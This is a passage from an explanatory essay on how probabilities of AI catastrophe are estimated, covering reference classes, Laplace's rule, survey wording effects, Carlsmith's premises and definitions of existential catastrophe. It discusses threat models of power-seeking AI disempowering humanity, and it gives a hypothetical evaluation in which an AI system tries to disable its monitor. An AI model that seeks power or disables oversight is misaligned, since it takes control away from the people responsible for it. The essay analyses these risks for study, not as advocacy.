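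Neither draw is really random. If AI will share whatever made humans so dangerous, then orangutans don't belong in the class and the figure goes back to 50%. On the other hand, humanity is unlike a typical large mammal because there are billions of people, spread across the world, and they can foresee the danger. Choosing between 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% requires knowing why the mammoths died, the same question about causes that the species analogy raised.

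Timing also requires a judgement. The megafauna extinctions were spread over about 36,000 years, so if AI acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. If the amount of computation matters instead, 50 years could be plenty of time. Freitas-Groff gave weight to both possibilities.

He then did similar calculations for other classes. These are his results for the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives:

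| Reference class | What stands in for human extinction | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | about 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | An incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.5% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
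| Other alleged extinction threats | Extinction from asteroids, bioterrorism and so on | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

(The summary gives 0.1% as the maximum for AI systems to date, but that is the ten-year figure. The yearly maximum of 0.0104% comes to about 0.5% over 50 years.)

Some of these rows deserve very little weight. The 58.5% for consumer products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and recalls for faults such as defective airbags are weak evidence about the risk of human extinction. For the row on AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff fitted curves to a handful of deaths and extended them to 8 billion. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns readers to be very sceptical.

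More data wouldn't necessarily help. Among the other alleged threats, bioterrorism has the highest figure, 0.056% over 50 years. It comes from a *power law*, a curve on which events become rarer in a regular way as they become deadlier. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended another power law, fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks of every kind, and got 3 in a billion over the same period. Bioterrorism is a kind of terrorism, so it can't be more likely to cause extinction than terrorism as a whole, yet the first figure is nearly 200,000 times the second. titotal recommends not taking the 3 in a billion very seriously either. The data cover death tolls across three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

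Governments and corporations don't appear in the table because Freitas-Groff used them only to estimate what share of resources AI might control. By his measures, they hold about 20% of resources. He combined that figure with those for other classes and got an average of 16% to 26% for the share that superhuman AI would control, several times his averages for extinction. People might still direct the AI that manages those resources, so this share isn't a probability of permanently losing control.

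Freitas-Groff puts the prior on extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. To reach 90%, someone who starts at 1 in 6 needs evidence with a combined Bayes factor of 45, while someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a factor of about 90,000. The range also depends on superhuman AI arriving soon, because the 50 years begin with its arrival. Someone who gives it only a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 should at least halve these prior probabilities.

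### Two ways to take an average

The last row of the table contains two averages of the same classes, and one is more than a hundred times the other. To see why, take two classes with equal weight and base rates of 10% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averaged odds in this way instead of probabilities, but for small numbers it makes little difference.)

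The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one class is the right guide and the weights are the forecaster's credences about which one it is. The law of total probability then gives

$$P(\text{extinction})=\sum_i P(\text{class } i \text{ is the right guide})\times p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the base rate in class *i*. A half chance that the right answer is 10% contributes 5 percentage points, and no other class can cancel them, however low its base rate.

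The geometric mean makes more sense if the base rates are noisy measurements of a single quantity, with errors that multiply. It is also easy to update, because if new evidence multiplies the odds in every class by 10, it multiplies the geometric mean of the odds by 10. But one very low estimate can reduce it greatly, and a single zero makes it zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the lowest estimate above zero. This explains why the geometric mean for AI systems to date is larger than the arithmetic mean, which would be impossible if he had calculated both from the same small numbers.

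For reference classes, the arithmetic mean seems better justified, because the main uncertainty is about which class to trust. It gives a figure near 4%, but only with Freitas-Groff's weights. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to other alleged extinction threats, and far less to the rest. Using only the first two classes, with 10% of the weight on species, would give 0.67%.

### When the event has never happened

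None of the inventions that people might have expected to cause human extinction has done so. The base rate is therefore zero, but a prior of zero would be absurd, since no evidence could raise it. There is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

Suppose each threatening invention has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* safe inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so high values of *p* become less credible as *n* grows. Averaging over the values of *p* that remain gives the chance that the next invention causes extinction:

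$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's equal spread is Beta(1, 1), one of a family called *Beta distributions*, which describe how likely each value of *p* is. After *n* safe inventions, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1. It gives 0.5/(*n* + 1).

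The result depends on which inventions count as threatening. Freitas-Groff included any invention for which he could make up a plausible extinction story, and counted them in three ways. His published answers correspond to the values of *n* below.

| What he counted | *n*, roughly | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, estimated from the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening | 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% |
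| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% |

As *n* grows with no extinctions, Laplace's answer approaches twice the other rule's. Other Beta priors differ much more. Both rules start at 50% before the first invention, but Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts at 1% and gives 0.125% after seven safe inventions. Freitas-Groff thinks his own figures are probably too high for this reason, and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. Whether starting at 50% is justified depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when the evidence doesn't favor any of them.

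A short record also rules out very little. If every threatening invention had a 48% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving seven of them. The record alone therefore can't support a prior of one in a million, even though sceptics are right that people have always worried about new technology and have always been fine.

### Nobody observes their own extinction

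Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets make seven dangerous inventions. If each invention has a 30% chance of killing everyone on its planet, people survive on about 82 planets. If the chance is 1%, they survive on about 932. In both cases the survivors look back on seven safe inventions out of seven, because nobody is left to observe any other record. This is the survivorship problem.

How much evidence the record provides about the risk depends on how the survivors reason. If they take their existence as given, they were certain to find a perfect record whatever the risk was, so the Bayes factor is 1 and they should ignore the record. If they treat their survival as something that might not have happened, the record is 0.932/0.082, or about 11, times as probable if the risk was 1% as if it was 30%, and calculations like Laplace's are legitimate. Philosophers disagree about which approach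 is right.

Freitas-Groff notes that the problem mostly affects natural risks, such as asteroids, because people could only have evolved on a planet that had avoided the worst of them for a very long time. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are too recent for much selection of this kind. The problem is also less serious for milder catastrophes, because if an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have known about it.

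### Letting several classes set the starting point

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated when AGI might arrive without starting at 50%. He used what he called *semi-informative priors*, which draw on general facts about what kind of project AGI is but deliberately leave out how well AI research is going.

Davidson treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could succeed or fail. If *f* is the probability of success in the first year, then after *n* years of failure the probability for the next year is

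$$\frac{1}{n+1/f}$$

This is Laplace's rule when *f* = 1/2. Davidson chose a much lower *f* by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, developments that transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. None of them matched AGI closely, but each made some values of *f* look too high or too low. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. By 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the central value gave a 1 in 364 chance of AGI in the following year.

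Davidson used the formula to estimate when AGI would arrive, but it could also apply to extinction. Suppose the available reference classes support an *f* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for the first threatening invention. After seven safe inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction would be between 0.1% and 5.9%. The seven inventions barely change the lower figure. This approach is more sensible than starting at 50%, but the result depends almost entirely on the choice of *f*, and people can disagree about that just as they disagree about reference classes.

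### Is any class close enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to the next one, while an insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data. Geopolitical events are harder to class, but Tetlock points out that forecasters in 2015 could have treated Greece leaving the euro, which would have been unprecedented, as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much further from its supposed precedents than a Greek exit was.

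Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. No comparable theory connects a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an AI that kills everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that animal extinctions and industrial accidents are no evidence of whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The point about development doesn't count against Freitas-Groff, who assumes that superhuman AI arrives. The point about control is much stronger, because a car recall or a supernova has no bearing on whether people can control something more capable than they are. The species class has some bearing on it, but it is the class in which choosing apes rather than primates changes the answer by a factor of more than 50.

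Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of base rates can show what range is reasonable. That is right, but the range is so wide that it excludes only the extremes. The lack of a suitable class also undermines low priors. Anyone who says the risk must be tiny because no technology has ever wiped us out is using a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to it as much as to the mammoths.

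### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky complains in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people use the outside view to end arguments. He agrees that it works for some predictions. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have predicted the date better by asking only "When did I finish last time?"

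Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing balls from one barrel. The method is reliable when the new case is no more unlike the old ones than they are unlike each other, and when much the same causes operate each time. He thinks AI that improves itself fails this test, and that people therefore end up playing "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. His example involves three players:

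| Who chose the class | Reference class | What it suggests about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | It won't happen, because such beliefs have always been wrong |
| The economist Robin Hanson | Jumps in growth, such as farming and industry | The economy starts doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on as before will be badly wrong |

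Yudkowsky says that after the event, people will declare that AI resembled whichever reference class turned out to fit. He would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that forecasters should be judged by how well grounded their concepts are. "Farming" and "industry" describe things with a known history, and Yudkowsky's concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improvement" need a track record too. This reply is fair, because reasoning about causes can be just as selective as choosing a reference class. But it doesn't show that farming and AI belong in the same reference class, and it is hard to believe that they do.

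By the barrel test, most of Freitas-Groff's classes are collections of analogies, because an AI system is much less like a gorilla or a car than gorillas are like each other. But he recommends using a base rate only as a starting point, then adjusting the odds in response to other arguments, including intuitive ones. He also thinks reference class tennis can be informative, because it shows which comparison each person's number depends on. In his results, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be.

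## How wording, decomposition and values change the number

Two people who agree on every reference class could still report different probabilities if they answer different questions. The word "framing" covers several such effects. Rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. Breaking the question into steps can also change the answer, although the steps should multiply back to the original probability. Values can change the question, because people's values affect which outcomes they count as a catastrophe. Wording effects are errors, because a coherent person gives equivalent questions the same answer, but someone who adopts a new definition of catastrophe should expect their number to change.

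### Several wordings in one survey

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different groups different questions about extinction. No researcher saw more than one of the three versions, so differences between the groups should mostly reflect the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

| What the researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
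|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction, or disempowerment about as severe and permanent | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not have the highest figures. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a smaller survey in 2022 had the same two medians. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Kahneman found something similar in 1983, when people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

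The doubled median overstates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only a fifth.

Questions about timing produced a bigger difference. The researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the probability that it would exist by certain years, and others gave the year by which it would reach certain probabilities. These are two ways of describing the same beliefs, but the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first survey in the series, had already reported such an effect in all its prediction questions. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey teams average the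 two.

This matters for estimates of the chance of catastrophe by a given date, because they depend partly on how soon people expect such AI to arrive. How a survey asks about timing could therefore change someone's estimate for catastrophe by 2050 without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered a version of the first question in the table, to which the organisers had added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" AI. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

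Many respondents may also have no settled opinion for the wording to distort. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Some of them probably formed their opinions while answering the survey.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer of 2% looked sensible because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

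The institute then gave the same group a list of events and their probabilities. The list included a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The institute then asked the group to estimate each risk as "1 in X". Their median for extinction by AI was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

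Asking for percentages may inflate estimates of AI risk, but the list may have lowered them just as artificially. To many people, 1% feels like the bottom of the scale, so they might write 1% or 2% when they mean "very unlikely". When the institute later removed the rarest events from the list, several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability still on it. They seem to have used the numbers to rank extinction below everything else they had seen. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is good evidence of their credence, and many of them may not have had a precise one.

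The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers could give some people the rare examples as percentages, and give others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die. Some evidence suggests that format matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% risk as smaller than a 1 in 20 risk, so they might need a higher percentage to express the same worry. But this effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

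It is unclear how far the result applies to experts. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute suggested that experts would be less affected because most already held considered views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 600. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

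Karger suggests testing different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Researchers could then ask about extinction in whichever format produced the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others. A better format would reduce errors in how people use small numbers, but someone who can accurately estimate deaths from bee stings may still have no idea how dangerous AI is.

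### When the reported question was not the one asked

Survey answers can also be misreported. In its first LEAP release, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario from three options as the best match for reality.

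Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expert should then predict that 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%, of the panel will choose "rapid". Another expert might think rapid progress is impossible but expect 29% of the panel to choose it by mistake. Both give the same answer, so you can't infer from it how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is.

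The institute chose this design because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fully repair the data, because at least one respondent admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too.

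The error doesn't affect LEAP's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, since the experts were told which scenario to assume. But it would be a mistake to use 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario when combining those estimates into one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Decomposition is meant to help people who can't judge a large question directly. Carlsmith divided the question of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. These are his estimates from 2021:

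| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
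| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication uses the chain rule of probability:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n)=P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

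The table shows people where they disagree. Someone who accepts every estimate except the two of 40%, and would put both at 80%, gets 21% instead of 5%. They then need to argue with Carlsmith only about those two premises.

Splitting an argument into more premises can lower the final probability even when it adds no information. If a claim has a probability of 90% and someone splits it into two equally likely steps, each step should get about 95%. But people are often reluctant to go above 90% for anything. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Carlsmith warns about this problem and includes an appendix on multi-step arguments.

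Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won. There is good reason to think 2% was too low, although one surprising result doesn't prove it. Surviving the early stages would show that Trump's support was stronger than Silver had thought, so his chance of surviving the later ones should have been well above 50%.

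The same problem could affect Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, people would have learned that their safeguards were poor. Carlsmith's 40% is meant to account for that lesson, but it is hard to imagine having learned it. Yudkowsky also complains that a list of stages usually describes only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's premises, for example, leave out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so his 5% estimate does not cover every kind of AI catastrophe.

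These problems don't make it wrong to multiply the estimates. Judging the whole story at once has its own bias, because detail can make a story seem more likely, as the question about losing control suggests. A sensible check is to merge some steps and see whether the result looks right. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth estimates together imply that if people can build such AI and have strong incentives to do so, there is about a 10% chance that they will permanently lose power to it by 2070. Anyone who finds 10% much too low or too high has reason to revise at least one of the three estimates.

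### Stories about survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable AI that has dangerous goals.

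Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each fails with a probability of 50%, and the failures are independent, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each fails with a probability of 90%, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work through several cases, including people who have more faith in one route than in the others:

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
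|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine about each route. (The paper describes this as a gap in the chance of *survival*, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

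Each figure in the table is the chance that a route works if the earlier ones have failed, so the calculation doesn't require the routes to be independent. This matters because the same problem could defeat several routes. If AI systems turn out to be very hard to understand, for instance, both alignment and oversight will probably fail. Suppose each of the four routes has a 50% chance of failing, but they always fail together. The chance of destruction is then 50%, rather than the roughly 6% it would be if they failed independently.

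Survival stories put the burden of proof on sceptics, as Cappelen and colleagues intend. A sceptic who finds every story of destruction speculative may notice that the stories of survival are speculative too. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. He multiplies the probabilities that each of his premises is true, and the survival stories approach multiplies the probabilities that each story fails. Someone who puts all of these probabilities at 50% gets a 6% chance of catastrophe from four survival stories and 1.6% from six premises, only because there are more premises.

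The answer changes much more if survival requires several things to go right. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that it does, and that catastrophe can happen in many ways. If humanity must pass four tests, each with a 50% chance, its chance of survival is 6% and the risk of catastrophe is 94%. The disagreement between a 6% risk and a 94% risk is about how the world works, specifically whether one success is enough to save humanity or one failure is enough to destroy it. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high, while leaving out ways to fail makes it look too low.

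Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the chance of destruction from exceeding 5%. They consider this a strong commitment for an optimist, but it isn't obviously unreasonable. Plenty of people would give well-funded engineers a 75% chance of solving a problem.

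Their case is stronger over the few thousand years they have in mind. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% over 45 years but 86% over 2,000 years. The longer period also means their figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. They also define destruction differently, including the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices but excluding AI merely holding political power.

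### Do scientists have to make value judgements?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they do, even when they are only deciding whether a hypothesis is true. His argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis, goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
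3. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner pointed out that people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

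Suppose an official must decide whether to treat an AI system as safe enough to release. Let *p* be the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, *C* the cost of releasing a system that does, and *D* the cost of holding back one that wouldn't. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

$$pC<(1-p)D,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{D}{C+D}$$

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as needlessly holding a system back, the threshold is 1%, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two officials who agree that the probability of catastrophe is 3% could therefore disagree about whether the system is "safe" without disagreeing about any fact.

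Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the probability is 3% and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey noted that a scientist often can't know how people will use a result. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a level of confidence that is enough for one may not be enough for the other. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. That seems wrong, because someone can have a credence of 3% without also accepting that 3% is the correct number.

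A better reply is that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave the example of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which of the same liver slides showed cancer, and someone had to decide how to count the borderline cases. A test of an AI system could require a similar choice. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the system clearly tries to disable its monitor 10 times and does something ambiguous another 20 times. The rate is 1% or 3%, depending on whether the ambiguous runs count. An evaluator who thinks missing a dangerous system is much worse than raising a false alarm has a reason to count them.

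Jeffrey could answer that the evaluator should report both rates. That works for one choice, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations to report. In practice someone has to choose a default model, and their view of which mistakes are worse may affect that choice.

This applies to priors as well. Someone might choose Laplace's rule over a prior that starts lower because it seems more cautious. Decision-makers may then count the same caution twice. Suppose an analyst's honest estimate is 1%, but the analyst reports 5% to be safe. An official who has already set a low threshold of 2%, because a catastrophe would be so bad, then blocks a system they would have approved at 1%. Jeffrey's division of labour may be impossible to follow perfectly, but the risk of double counting is a good reason to follow it as closely as possible and to state any defaults chosen out of caution.

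### Which outcomes count

Even Jeffrey's scientist must be told which event's probability to estimate. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines several definitions. The simplest is the extinction of the human species, but humanity will die out eventually, so the definition should at least say "premature" extinction. Greaves also argues that, from an impartial point of view, human extinction need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings (able to have experiences that are good or bad for them) replace humans. This leads to a definition based on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

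That still leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people have terrible lives. Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But under that definition, helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it happened to lead to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves prefers to use the loss of *expected* value, which depends on what the event makes likely rather than on what happens to follow. Another definition uses the loss of humanity's potential, which Greaves suggests is equivalent when properly understood.

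Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead judge the future by human welfare. By that standard, human extinction is a disaster even if happy machines survive.

To see how much this matters, suppose a forecaster divides the possible effects of AI this century as follows:

- 3%: humans die out, and sentient AI systems with good lives replace them.
- 2%: humans die out, and only AI without experiences remains.
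- 4%: humans survive under permanent AI rule and have terrible lives.
- 6%: humans survive under permanent AI rule and have good lives.
- 85%: none of these things happens.

The forecaster's "probability of AI catastrophe" is then any of these:

| What counts as a catastrophe | Outcomes included | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | 2% | 2% |
| Human extinction | 3% + 2% | 5% |
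| Loss of most of the future's value, judged impartially | 2% + 4% | 6% |
| Loss of most human welfare | 3% + 2% + 4% | 9% |
| Permanent loss of human control | 3% + 2% + 4% + 6% | 15% |

A forecaster with a single set of beliefs could give a figure of 2% or 15%. Some rows require further value judgements. The impartial row leaves out the first outcome only on the assumption that the machines' lives are about as valuable as the human lives they replaced. Carlsmith's 95% for his sixth premise also depends partly on how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently, and someone who thinks that AI might govern better would choose a lower number.

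### The burden of proof and the biased answer

Values can also determine who bears the burden of proof. People who disagree about which mistake is worse will want different policies when the evidence is inconclusive. But a burden of proof is a rule about what to do, and it doesn't determine anyone's prior. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but doesn't have to lower that estimate.

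People make this mistake in both directions with AI. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove their systems are safe may start at 50%, and someone who thinks regulators should have to prove danger may start at 0.1%. Either rule might be good policy. A person could, without contradiction, estimate the risk at 2% and still demand proof of safety, because a 2% chance of losing everything is a lot.

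A question that depends on values can have an unbiased answer. "What is the chance that AI causes a future with much less human welfare?" depends on values because someone had to decide that human welfare is what matters. A forecaster who doesn't share that view can still answer the question accurately, just as a vegetarian can forecast the price of beef. An answer is biased when the forecaster's hopes or fears change their credence even though the evidence and the question stay the same.

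Karger recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's paraphrase, Khan felt obliged to be an optimist and so would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%. Optimism may suit a regulator, but it isn't evidence about AI. If Khan lowered her estimate for that reason, it was biased downwards, even though 15% is three times the median AI researchers gave.

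## Objective Bayesian priors: indifference, counting and simplicity

If wording, definitions and hopes can all change a prior, a rule that turned evidence directly into a number would be very useful. Objective Bayesians think such rules exist, at least for many questions. The best known come from the physicist E. T. Jaynes and the philosopher Jon Williamson. If the rules worked for AI, a sceptic at 0.1% and a worrier at 50% who had the same evidence could work out which of them had made a mistake.

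### Match what is known and add nothing else

Wilde and Williamson (2015), in *Bayesianism and Information*, distinguish three kinds of Bayesian. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, of which 40 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. A strict subjectivist allows any coherent credences about the next ball drawn, even 90% for red. An empirically based subjectivist requires 40% for red, the known frequency, but lets people divide the other 60% as they like. An objective Bayesian also requires an even split of that 60%, with 30% for blue and 30% for green.

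The argument for the even split is that nothing in the evidence favours blue over green. Someone who gives blue 50% and green 10% is acting as if they had evidence that blue is more common. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, also defend the rule by its worst-case losses. Suppose forecasters receive a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. With 30% on each colour, the penalty is 1.7 whether the ball is blue or green. With 50% on blue and 10% on green, it is 1 if the ball is blue but 3.3 if it is green. If nobody knows which colour is more common, the even split has the smallest worst-case penalty.

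Three rules put this idea into practice. The *principle of indifference* gives equal probability to possibilities between which the evidence doesn't discriminate. The *maximum entropy* rule also covers partial evidence. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The maximum entropy rule is to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the evidence. For the bag, the 40/30/30 split has an entropy of 1.57, higher than the 1.36 of the 40/50/10 split. With no evidence to fit, the rule gives every possibility the same probability, so indifference is a special case, as *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2015) shows. In one of Jaynes's examples, all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual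 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives probabilities that rise from 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

The third rule is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

Few philosophers accept the whole programme. *Invariant Equivocation*, which contributes to it, calls objective Bayesianism a minority view with a small but dedicated group of advocates. A review for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) quotes Williamson as saying that evidence doesn't always fully determine the probabilities, so he doesn't promise a unique answer in every case. Still, the programme's basic demand is reasonable. Anyone who is very confident about AI, in either direction, should be able to name the evidence for that confidence.

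### Indifference gives several answers for AI

Suppose someone has no evidence about AI catastrophe and applies the principle of indifference. The answer depends on how they divide the possibilities:

| Possibilities | Prior on catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
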